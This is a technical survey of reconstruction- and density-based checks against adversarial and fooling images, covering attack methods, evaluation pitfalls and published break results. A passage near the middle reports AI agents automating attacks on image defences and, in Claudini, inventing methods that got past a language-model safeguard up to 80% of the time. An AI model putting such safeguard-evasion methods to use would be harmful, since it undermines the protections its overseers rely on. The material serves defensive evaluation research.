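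Expectation over transformation is a method for attacking defences that use randomness. The attacker knows how the defence draws its random numbers but not which ones it will draw next, so they run the defence many times on the same image, average the gradients and use the average to update the image. This works because the gradient of an average outcome is the average of the gradients. The evaluator should score the finished image on fresh random draws, since an image that passes only with the draws used to make it isn't a reliable attack.

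Where a defence contains a long optimisation, Athalye and colleagues also suggest changing what the attacker searches over. Against a reconstruction check, the attacker can choose a code z and a small offset d, and submit

x = G(z) + d, with ‖d‖ < η.

Every image that a check with a perfect search would accept has this form, so the attacker can consider only such images without missing any that would pass. The defender's actual search may miss the code and reject the image, so the attacker still has to test it on the real system. Freiberger and colleagues' search through the Stable Diffusion decoder was this kind of attack with d = 0, although it did not have to pass a check.

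If any of the following expectations fails, masking may be making a defence look stronger than it is. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one. An attacker who can see the weights should do better than one who can't. Random sampling should not find images that a gradient search misses. A larger allowance for changes should bring more successes, and with no limit at all the attack should always succeed. But masking can be present even when all of these expectations hold. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat passing these tests as proof that a defence was sound.

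An unlimited attack should always succeed, so an evaluator can run a control experiment for fooling images by dropping the requirement that people must not recognise the result. The attack should then succeed nearly every time, because a genuine picture of class t normally passes the check and gets the right label. If the attack still fails, the search is too weak, and its failure to find fooling images is not evidence that the check works.

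### Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, a classifier that can reject images altered by up to a given distance can be turned into one that correctly labels images altered by up to half that distance.

The proof starts from a classifier that can also reject. Call it robust around a real image x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given an input x̂, it works as follows:

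1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts, it returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects, it searches for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of x′.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂, the search in step 2 always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. The detector accepts x′, so by assumption it labels x′ correctly, and the new classifier returns the right answer. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, in that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

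The construction is impractical because step 2 requires searching a region with hundreds or thousands of dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts, which is generally intractable. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that this matters more than the computation, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data, and nobody knows how to make up for that shortage even with unlimited computation at the time of use. A very strong detector should therefore be about as surprising as an equally strong classifier at half the distance.

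Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9 in L2 distance. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier of the time reached 30%. Either the detector was an unrecognised breakthrough, or the attacks used to test it were too weak. Most of the 14 were tested only against attacks that ignored the detector. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees match the factor of two much more closely. One such classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and one such detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

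The theorem gives reason to doubt that a reconstruction check will stop adversarial examples, but it doesn't rule out rejecting fooling images, because its definition of robustness covers only the neighbourhood of real images. A system could accept everything within η + δ of a real photograph, label it with AlexNet, and reject everything else. If no fooling image comes that close, the system rejects them all. Its labels near real photographs would still be as fragile as AlexNet's, and Tramèr's construction would only reproduce AlexNet's mistakes. Perfect rejection of fooling images therefore doesn't imply a robust classifier, so a high rejection rate doesn't by itself warrant the suspicion that the 12 detectors do.

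The theorem is no longer useful if ε is made large enough to include the fooling images. Tramèr notes that an L2 distance of 8.9 is already much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. Static is farther still, about 16 from any black-and-white digit. With ε that large, the definition would require the system to treat a genuine 7 as an attack on some nearby 1, and either reject it or call it a 1.

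### What counts as a success

A defender can make any check look strong by lowering η, but this also rejects more genuine images. In a fair test, the evaluator fixes the false rejection rate first, sets η to match, and then lets the attacker work against that η. Bryniarski and colleagues report success at a false rejection rate of 5%, a common choice, and again at 50%, which they regard as an extreme upper bound. Two checks tested at different rates can't be compared unless the evaluators publish the whole curve of attack success against false rejections.

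The share of attack images that a check catches is also misleading, because an image that doesn't fool the classifier does no harm if it passes the check. If a check accepts all 100 attack images but only 10 of them fool the classifier, it has caught 0% of the images, yet only 10% of the attacks have worked. Qin and colleagues therefore measure the "undetected rate", the share of all attempts that get the attacker's label and pass the check.

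For adversarial examples, that is usually enough. The limit ε stands in for human judgement, because people presumably still see the original object if the change is small. Fooling images have no such limit, so a person has to confirm that they don't show the object the classifier reports. Otherwise, the easiest attack would be to submit a real photograph of a lion, which scores high for "lion" and passes the check.

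A joint attack can move towards the same result, because lowering the reconstruction error makes the image more like those the generator can produce. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Qin, Frosst and colleagues measured this effect with a check built on a capsule network, a design that represents each class separately. They attacked pictures of house numbers, changing no pixel by more than 16/255, and had five people label each picture. Some attacks made without access to the model's weights fooled the classifier and passed the check. People gave 69.7% of these the label the attacker wanted, compared with 14.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary network. If an attacker tries to turn a 3 into an 8 and people agree that the result is an 8, the classifier has made no mistake, so counting the picture as a failure makes the defence look worse than it is.

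Leaving human judgement out of a test can also make a defence look better. Qin and colleagues' 2019 study included digits with black and white swapped. The ordinary network with the plain check misread 88.1% of them, and the check flagged every misread digit. This counts as good detection, and rejecting a digit is better than mislabelling it. But people read these digits easily, so a human judge would call the rejections false, and a 5% false rejection rate measured on ordinary digits doesn't include them.

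An image can pass the check without looking like its label, and assuming otherwise would be a more serious mistake. On CIFAR-10, the images from the 2020 attacks did not reliably resemble the target class and were much harder to identify than clean pictures. Any that nobody could identify were in effect fooling images, and a defender who extended the house-number result to CIFAR-10 without looking at the images would have missed them.

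The answers that judges can choose from also affect the result. Participants in the house-number study had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, which is reasonable for altered digits but would force people to label static as a digit. A test of fooling images needs a "none of these" answer, and genuine pictures mixed in to show how often people fail to recognise those. An attempt counts as a success if the classifier gives the target label with high confidence, the check accepts the image at the agreed false rejection rate, and people can't say what the image shows. If 60 of 100 attempts meet the first two conditions, and people recognise the target in 45 of those and nothing in the other 15, the attacker's success rate is 15%.

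### Handing the attack to an AI agent

Building an adaptive attack has traditionally been slow work for specialists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed all ten detection methods it examined. By 2020, most designers of defences knew they should attack their own work, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

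By 2025, AI agents had begun to automate attacks on image defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed limit per pixel. It breaks a defence if it pushes accuracy below half the normal level. In the first round of tests, the best agent on published defences ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. The cost per defence ranged from $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model.

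The agents worked in stages, which shows where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. When it had a defence running but could not get gradients, the cause was almost always a step with no straightforward derivative. In one case, the agent supplied a stand-in gradient that added up the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. The agents also failed on all 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. An agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence is sound, because masked gradients and awkward code can stop an agent just as they once misled human evaluators.

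Results improved within months. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences. Their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Much stronger models have since replaced those, so 37% probably understates what agents can do today.

Agents have since invented attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Code and Codex repeatedly proposed, ran and revised attack algorithms against language models. Their best method got past one safeguard up to 80% of the time, while existing methods stayed below 50%. *Claudini* argues that defences should, at a minimum, be tested against this kind of automated search.

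Adaptive testing still changes results for image defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examines defences for AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when attackers did not know about it and 8.3% when they did. For a defence that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. These figures are rough because the test covered 60 pages. It counted the worst result from several attacks on each page and scored the attacks on fresh noise.

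Automated evaluation is harder to apply to fooling images. A program can score *AutoAdvExBench* without a human judge because the benchmark limits how much each pixel can change. An agent asked only for images that pass a check and get the label "lion" could get a perfect score by submitting photographs of lions. A second model could judge whether the images are recognisable, but the attacks on CLIP suggest that the agent might then find images that fool that model too. For now, people have to look at the images the check accepts.

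## Does a small reconstruction error show that a real image is nearby?

A small reconstruction error proves only that the generator can output something close to the input. To conclude that a real image is nearby, we also need premise 1 of the argument for the check, that everything the generator can output is realistic. An adaptive attacker will look for unrealistic images that the generator can output, because a check that searches over latent codes can reconstruct them almost perfectly.

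### Latent codes far from those used in training

The numbers in a GAN's training codes are usually drawn from a bell curve. If a code has 20 numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is between 2.4 and 6.7 in 99.8% of draws. Training barely constrains what the generator does with a code of length 30, but that code still produces an image. Invert-and-Classify starts its search from a code of ordinary length, but Jalal and colleagues didn't limit how far the search could go. If a code far outside the usual range produces stripes, the check can accept a striped image.

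Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only take weighted sums, can copy some inputs perfectly at any distance from its training data. When fully trained, the network keeps only the few directions in which the training images vary most. Those directions span a flat surface with no edge, and the network returns every point on it unchanged. A point can therefore move along the surface, away from all the training data, with zero reconstruction error.

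Networks with ReLU units can behave similarly, because they also become linear far enough from the training data. Bouman and Heskes found regions far from the data with near-perfect reconstruction in small two-dimensional examples. An image network can't reproduce points arbitrarily far away, because its last layer usually restricts pixels to the valid range, so they also tested a network with this restriction on MNIST.

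They trained it only on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a latent code of two numbers, which let them map the whole latent space. They decoded each point on a grid, passed the resulting image back through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error. At the point (−4.2, −5.2), in an area of low error outside the training data, they found an image that shared some features with the digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. These are probably sums of squared differences, since the average squared difference can't exceed 1 when pixels are between 0 and 1. The L2 errors would then be about 0.12 and 2.9. Any tolerance high enough to accept even one training digit would also accept this image.

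A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, had a similar flaw between the two classes, where one code produced a mixture of a 0 and a 1 with an error of 0.022. The lowest error for any training digit was 1.61. Some low-error areas were harmless, such as one containing an unusually slanted 1, which a digit reader should accept. Whether flaws appeared depended on the random seed, the choice of digits and even the training epoch, so finding none in one trained network is weak evidence that another has none.

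To pass, these images had to keep a small error after being encoded and decoded. A check that searches over codes is easier to pass, because any image the decoder can produce has an error of zero if the search finds its code. However, the experiment had no classifier, so it doesn't show how many of these non-digits would get a confident label. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) reports both problems together in a different setting, where the attacked classifier took latent codes as input instead of images. The classifier sometimes gave confident wrong labels to codes far from the training data, and the decoder then failed to produce a plausible image.

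### Autoencoders that copy unfamiliar inputs

An autoencoder is trained to copy its training images, and usually nothing in that training stops it from also learning to copy inputs unlike them. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls this "outlier reconstruction". *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, lists it as a known limitation of expressive autoencoders.

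In the extreme case, a network whose code has as many numbers as the image can copy every pixel unchanged, so it can reconstruct static as well as it reconstructs digits. Some researchers blamed this shortcut for the whole problem, and others replied that a small enough code prevents it. Bouman and Heskes chose a code of two numbers for this reason and still found their non-digits, so the shortcut can't be the only cause. They also review another explanation, that familiar and unfamiliar images share low-level features. A decoder that has learned to draw strokes may also draw them in arrangements that form no digit.

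*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) treats reconstruction as moving an input to the nearest image the generator can produce, plus some random error. Real photographs have much larger errors than generated images when the generator is weak, but similar errors when it is strong. A defender with a strong generator can therefore lower the tolerance, but the errors may have fallen only because the generator copies everything better. The defender has to measure the errors on unrecognisable images too to find out whether this is the case.

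### A decoder that can copy noise

Jalal and colleagues had no good generator for ImageNet, so they tried a deep image prior, which is an untrained convolutional network with a fixed random code. For each input, the system adjusts the network's weights until the output resembles that input. The network tends to reproduce natural structure before noise, so stopping early gives a cleaned-up copy. If the fitting runs too long, the copy also includes the attacker's noise.

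After a few fitting steps, such a generator can output only rough shapes, but after enough steps it can reproduce very detailed inputs, including noise. A low error at that stage is almost no evidence that the input is realistic.

Jalal and colleagues had to tune the number of steps by experiment, and the best number depended on how strong the attack was. Early stopping also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 71% to between 35% and 50%, and accuracy under attack was between 30% and 50%. They used the prior to replace inputs, not to reject them, so these figures come from a defence against adversarial examples. Early stopping would probably work less well in a gate against fooling images, because the gate would have to run long enough to copy a photograph of a forest, and by then it might already have copied a simple pattern of coloured bands.

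### Noise that comes out as a clean digit

In *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues built noise images that an autoencoder turns into clean digits. A Type I attack changes the input a great deal while keeping the model's output the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They attacked a variational autoencoder, whose training keeps its codes close to a bell curve. They started with a real digit and changed its pixels to move the input away from the digit while keeping the autoencoder's copy close to it. The resulting image was noise, but the autoencoder's copy of it was a readable 1.

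This defeats a system that classifies the copy without checking the error, but it defeats a reconstruction check only if the noise is also close to its own copy. Sun and colleagues don't report that distance, but the triangle inequality gives a minimum for it. On MNIST, the noise was 0.611 from the original digit, measured as root-mean-square difference per pixel. The original's copy was typically 0.099 from the original and 0.059 from the noise's copy. The noise must therefore have been at least 0.611 − 0.099 − 0.059 = 0.453 from its own copy, on average. The same calculation works for their pictures of house numbers and faces.

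| Pictures | Noise to original | Between the two copies | Usual error on genuine pictures | Minimum error on the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.611 | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.453 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.270 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.308 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.239 |

For digits, multiplying these figures by 28 converts them to L2 distances. The usual error is then about 2.8 and the error on the noise is at least 12.7, so a tolerance of 4 accepts a typical digit and rejects the noise. On the other two datasets, the error on the noise is about six times the usual error. An improved attack would not help much, because an input that is reconstructed as a clean digit passes only if it is within the tolerance of that digit.

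In a second version, Sun and colleagues searched over latent codes and used the decoded image as the input. On MNIST, these inputs were 0.213 from the originals, and the copies of the inputs were 0.095 from the copies of the originals. The minimum reconstruction error is therefore 0.019, which is too low to tell whether a check would catch them. A check that searches over codes could copy such an image exactly, since the decoder produced it. The copy would then be the altered image rather than the clean digit, so this is another case of the decoder producing an unrealistic image.

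Small changes to a picture can ruin an autoencoder's copy of it. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, altered pictures slightly so that the autoencoder would output a different target picture. This was much harder than fooling a classifier. For 25 pairs of pictures, moving the copy closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in the change to the input. Aiming at the output directly only made it blurry, so they matched the target's latent code instead. Kos and colleagues got both approaches to work. They imagined an attack in which a sender compresses a picture of a kitten and the receiver's decoder produces a message asking for money. A reconstruction check would stop this attack, because the message is far from the kitten picture.

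### Faint patterns on a blank background

A generator can let fooling images through even if its only unrealistic output is a blank image. Suppose it can output a 28 by 28 image in uniform mid-grey. The attacker adds stripes or a chequerboard by moving every pixel up or down by an amount a. The squared differences add up to 784a², so the patterned image lies 28a from the blank. A tolerance of 4 therefore admits every such pattern with a below 4/28, or about 0.14. A change of that size is about 36 of the 255 steps between black and white, so the pattern is easy to see.

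On a black background, the attacker can only brighten pixels, but doesn't have to brighten all of them. If k pixels have brightness b and the rest stay black, the image is a distance of b√k from the blank image. The tolerance of 4 allows a brightness of 0.20 on half the pixels, 0.63 on 40 of them, or pure white on 15.

Spreading a change thinly across many pixels can have a large effect on a classifier, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples. Changing 784 pixels by 0.14 each gives a total change of about 110, while turning 15 pixels from black to white gives only 15. Each pixel can also move up or down, which makes about 10^236 possible patterns. A search may well find one that gets a confident label, although this calculation doesn't prove that such a pattern exists for any particular classifier.

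A generator trained on digits may not be able to output a blank image, but a defender can test this by submitting one. A good generator of photographs should be able to output a nearly blank image, because a real photograph of a clear sky or a bare wall is nearly blank. On a 256 by 256 colour picture, the tolerance of 22 from the earlier example allows a pattern of about 0.05 on every colour value. Such a pattern passes because the tolerance is too large for an image this plain, and the generator may not be at fault.

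### Why smooth images are easy to copy

A generator usually copies a sky better than a forest, which has more fine detail. Suppose a thin white hair lies on one of two neighbouring black pixels, with equal probability, and the latent code doesn't record which. If the decoder guesses, half the time it makes both pixels wrong by 1, so the total squared error averages 1. If it makes both pixels mid-grey, each is wrong by 0.5 and the total is always 0.5. The blurred copy looks less like a hair but has half the error. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes this effect in trained autoencoders, where slight blurring gives a lower error than guessing the details.

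The pattern appears in quite different models. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) reports that an autoencoder for small photographs made its largest errors in the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, found the same with the autoencoders of large image generators. They divided pictures into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and measured each patch's complexity by its compressed file size. In real photographs, the error was smallest in plain areas and rose with complexity.

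A single tolerance therefore doesn't suit all pictures. A tolerance high enough to accept a real forest photo can also accept images that differ a lot from a real sky photo. An attacker can exploit this with smooth or faint patterns. Smooth, regular patterns were also the kind that fooled AlexNet most reliably in 2015.

### The same bias in likelihoods

Models that assign a density to each image favour simple images even more clearly. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model with an exactly computable density, on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per colour value it would need to encode an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Glow needed 3.464 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for images of house numbers. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number image had a density about 2^3,300 times as high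 as a typical photograph. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. A model trained on house numbers did not prefer the photographs.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested whether simplicity was the cause. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each picture was a single colour, and measured the density at each stage. The density rose steadily as the pictures became simpler. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between compressed file size and the density from models trained on CIFAR-10 was below −0.9. File size alone would have detected unfamiliar pictures about as well as the trained model did.

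They then subtracted the compressed size from the model's estimate of how many bits the picture needs. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar picture gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Glow, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and on single-colour pictures from 0.024 to 1.000. It helped less on unfamiliar photographs. With another model, PixelCNN++, the AUROC on one collection of photographs fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

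*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) shows that the bias doesn't come from simple pictures in the training set. A Glow model trained on a single complex photograph still ranked new pictures in nearly the same order as one trained on all of CIFAR-10, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. A file-size correction like Serrà and colleagues' didn't remove the bias, and the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity as measured by JPEG compression. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in rectified flows, a newer type of model related to diffusion models.

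Kamkari and colleagues' distinction between density and probability also explains the one-way pattern. If a model gave such a high density to unfamiliar pictures that vary in many directions, those pictures would take up enough volume for the model to start generating them.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects the ranking by distorting each input before the model scores it, with more distortion for inputs that look less like a stored set of familiar examples. The correction works even if the model receives only noise in place of the input. This suggests that the correction comes mostly from the comparison with the stored examples and owes little to the density model.

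Reconstruction error probably shares some of this bias. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) discusses the widely observed pattern that autoencoder errors tend to be lower where the density is higher. But a reconstruction check also produces a copy that the defender can inspect to see what the system accepted.

### Attacks on detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Images of house numbers and clothes are easy tests in one respect, because nobody designed them to get past a detector. *HALO* (2025) describes attacks that make unfamiliar inputs look familiar by making the classifier's softmax output less even across the classes, and others that make familiar inputs look unfamiliar by making it more even. The attack also sharply reduced the AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance, a detector that doesn't depend on how even the output is. An attack designed for that detector would presumably have reduced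 its AUROC further.

Recent attacks on reconstruction error come mostly from research on AI-generated pictures. Detectors such as AEROBLADE treat a low error as a sign that a picture is generated rather than real. They pass the picture through an image generator's autoencoder, which copies its own generator's pictures unusually well. An attacker who wants a real photograph to look generated must therefore lower its error, which is also what an attacker must do to pass a reconstruction check.

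In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), Jiang, Yi and colleagues attacked AEROBLADE and two other reconstruction-based detectors. They used 5,000 real photographs and 5,000 generated pictures for each of four image generators. When the attacker knew the whole system and could change each pixel by at most 8/255, which is hard to notice, all three detectors' accuracy fell to nearly 0%, so they misclassified nearly all the real and generated pictures. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind its training data, accuracy averaged between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

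Jiang and colleagues say the attacks work because the detectors rely on small differences, which a slight change to the picture can overwhelm. Standard defences, including training on attacked pictures, helped little. Any check that depends on small differences in reconstruction error may have the same weakness, but this doesn't mean that static could pass as easily. If the check uses L2 distance and a perfect search, moving an input by some distance lowers its error by at most that distance. Changing every value of a 256 by 256 colour picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 14. That could bring a borderline input within the tolerance, but not one that starts far outside it.

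Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked in the opposite direction, raising the error of generated pictures to make them look real to detectors. They did this either by pushing the latent code away from its original value or by increasing the distance between the picture and its copy. The attack made all three detectors they tested substantially less accurate, and it still worked after compression and blurring. Against a reconstruction check, it would not help a fooling image pass, but it could get genuine photographs rejected.

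These studies start from recognisable pictures and change them slightly. Bouman and Heskes's search comes closer to an attack with fooling images, since it found non-digits with very low reconstruction errors, but it didn't involve a classifier. A full test would have to search for non-digits that fool a classifier and also have low reconstruction errors, just as Qin and colleagues searched for altered digits that did both.

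### What the remedies cost

The simplest repair is to reject any input whose best latent code is too long. For a code of 20 numbers, a length limit of 6.7 excludes only about one in a thousand codes drawn from the bell curve. Some genuine pictures may need longer codes, though, and would then be rejected. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) added to the reconstruction error the code's distance from the codes of familiar images, scaled by how much the familiar codes vary in each direction. This often improved detection. But Bouman and Heskes's mixture of a 0 and a 1 had a code between the two classes, close to the centre of the latent space, where neither check is likely to reject it. An adaptive attacker can also search only among codes that the limit allows.

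**Narrowing the generator.** A generator with a shorter code can output fewer images, but it also makes larger errors on genuine ones. Bouman and Heskes review a design that builds its copies from a memory of stored patterns. This limits the copying of unfamiliar inputs, but it makes the copies much worse and complicates training. Replacing ReLUs with smooth sigmoid units also reduced copying far from the training data, but deep sigmoid networks are hard to train, and unfamiliar inputs between classes were still copied. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* addresses the cause more directly by training the model to have a high error wherever training data are rare. However, training can correct only the regions it finds, so an attacker can still succeed by finding one it missed.

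A defender can measure reconstruction error with a perceptual distance instead of L2, which treats a faint pattern over the whole picture as a small change even if people notice it at once. LPIPS, a common perceptual distance, passes both pictures through an image classifier and compares the activity in its hidden layers, which matches human judgements of similarity better. When detecting pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1, Ricker and colleagues measured an average precision (a score with a maximum of 1) of 0.959 with LPIPS and 0.534 with mean squared pixel error. But LPIPS depends on a neural network, which an attacker can also fool, and both 2026 studies attacked AEROBLADE while it was using LPIPS. A low LPIPS distance also doesn't guarantee a low pixel distance, so the defender loses the limit on how much a small change to the input can lower the error.

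The defender could allow less error on plain pictures than on detailed ones. *DNA* (2026), a method for tracing which generator made a picture, multiplies its reconstruction score by a measure of smoothness. The measure is 1 for a single flat colour and falls as neighbouring pixels differ more, so the scores of detailed pictures are reduced more. In a reconstruction check, a similar correction would lower the tolerance for nearly blank pictures and so reject many that contain only faint stripes. But the attacker can choose how complex the input is. Faint random noise is hard to compress, so if the defender measures complexity by file size, a noisy pattern gets a higher tolerance than a striped one of the same strength. A strict tolerance for plain pictures also makes the check more likely to reject a real photograph of a clear sky if the camera has added a little grain.

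## If a real image is nearby, can the label still be wrong?

The label can still be wrong. Even if every premise of the argument for the check holds, an attacker can take a real photograph, alter it by less than η + δ and try to change the classifier's label. The check therefore forces the attacker to make an adversarial example instead of a fooling image.

The attacker also has more freedom than in a standard test of adversarial examples, where the evaluator supplies the starting image. Here the attacker can start from any real image and look for the one that the classifier most easily mislabels.

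### The condition for safety

In the gate-only design, the classifier receives the accepted image itself. The combination of gate and classifier is safe if the classifier labels every real image correctly and gives the same label to every input within η + δ of it. Every accepted input is within η + δ of a real image, so it gets that image's label.

Researchers usually report average accuracy instead. If a classifier correctly labels 96% of 10,000 test digits under attack, an attacker who can choose which digit to use still has 400 that fool it.

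The condition also requires the classes to be far apart. If a real 4 and a real 9 are less than 2(η + δ) apart, the image halfway between them is within η + δ of both, but it can't have both labels. With η = 4 and δ = 2, digits of different classes would have to be at least 12 apart. Tramèr noted that the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class is well below 8.9. No classifier can therefore meet the condition at that tolerance.

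A system can be safe without meeting the condition, because the check may reject the halfway image. But to rely on this, the defender would have to show that the generator can't copy any image the classifier gets wrong.

Classifying the copy instead of the input is easier because the copy is within δ of a real image, so the label only has to hold over that shorter distance. But that real image may belong to a different class from the input. Suppose someone alters a 4 slightly and the search returns a clean 9 within the tolerance. The classifier correctly labels the copy a 9, although people still see the input as a 4.

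### The numbers for a photograph

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 numbers. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 per number gives an L2 distance of about 19.4, because the square root of 150,528 is about 388. Changing every number by 8/255, a common limit in tests of adversarial examples, gives an L2 distance of about 12.2.

A standard attack can therefore stay within a tolerance of 19.4, even on a photograph that the generator copies badly. If the attacker's change is unrelated to the errors in the copy, the squares of their sizes add. A photograph with a reconstruction error of 15 then has an error of √(15² + 12.2²), or about 19.3, after the attack and still passes.

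Changes of this size are more than enough to fool a classifier. Athalye and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier protected by defences that first transform the picture, for example by compressing it. With a root-mean-square change of 0.05, they got their chosen label every time, even against the strongest of these defences. They also succeeded every time against another defence, which resizes and pads the picture at random, with changes of at most 8/255 per number.

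Tests and guarantees for ImageNet classifiers have usually covered L2 distances of about 0.5 to 3. The 8/255 change is about four times the upper end of that range, and the tolerance of 19.4 is more than six times the upper end. To bring η down to 3, a generator would have to copy genuine photographs with a root-mean-square error of about 0.008, or two of the 255 steps between black and white, and δ would still have to be zero.

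### MagNet and PixelDefend

Meng and Chen, who designed MagNet, proposed making it harder to attack by training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each input. They assumed an attacker who knew the design but not the weights. They also noted that MagNet might benefit from a more robust classifier behind it, which the safety condition requires.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past MagNet with only slightly larger changes to the images. An autoencoder makes its copy in a single differentiable pass, so an attacker can follow the gradient through it. An existing, unmodified attack also defeated APE-GAN, a similar defence that cleans images with a GAN. When Samangouei and colleagues compared MagNet with Defense-GAN, they tested MagNet against a strong white-box attack, and its accuracy on MNIST was between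 2.1% and 3.8%, depending on the classifier.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a density instead of a reconstruction. They found that adversarial examples tend to have a lower density than clean images, so their system changes each input to raise its density. It goes through the image one colour value at a time, replacing each with the most probable value within a fixed distance of the original. Under the strongest attack they tried, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70%.

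Those attacks targeted the classifier alone. When Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack the whole system, an ordinary classifier behind PixelDefend had 9% accuracy, compared with the 46% PixelDefend's designers had reported for changes of the same size. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of a classifier that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels), and the combination was no more robust than that classifier alone.

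### Two codes with nearby images and different labels

Jalal and colleagues looked for the worst that could happen to Invert-and-Classify, whatever the attacker does and however badly the search performs. Suppose that an attacker changes a real image x into x′, at a distance of at most ε, and both pass the check. The search has then found codes z and z′ whose images are within η of x and x′. Going from one copy to the other by way of x and x′ gives

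‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε.

The attack does harm only if the classifier treats the two copies differently. The "overpowered attack" of Jalal and colleagues therefore ignores x and x′ and searches directly for a pair of codes that will

maximise L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) while keeping ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε,

where L measures how much the classifier's two outputs differ.

The maximum is an upper bound on the harm because it covers every pair of copies that a real attack could produce, including pairs in which gradient descent got stuck at a poor code. If the two outputs for even the worst pair are nearly the same, no change of size ε can affect the system much.

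Finding a bad pair does not prove that an attack exists, because neither image has to be near a real one and the search may never return those two codes. With a loose tolerance, the bound also allows pairs that a classifier should label differently. If η = 4 and ε = 1.5, the two images can be 9.5 apart, which is enough for one to be a good image of a 4 and the other a good image of a 9.

Lowering η doesn't entirely solve this. If the generator is continuous, its input code can move gradually from one that gives a 3 to one that gives an 8. The label has to change somewhere on the way, so there are always pairs of images that are arbitrarily close together but have different labels. The classifier can only make the change gradual, so that it has low confidence in both labels and its outputs for the two images are almost equal.

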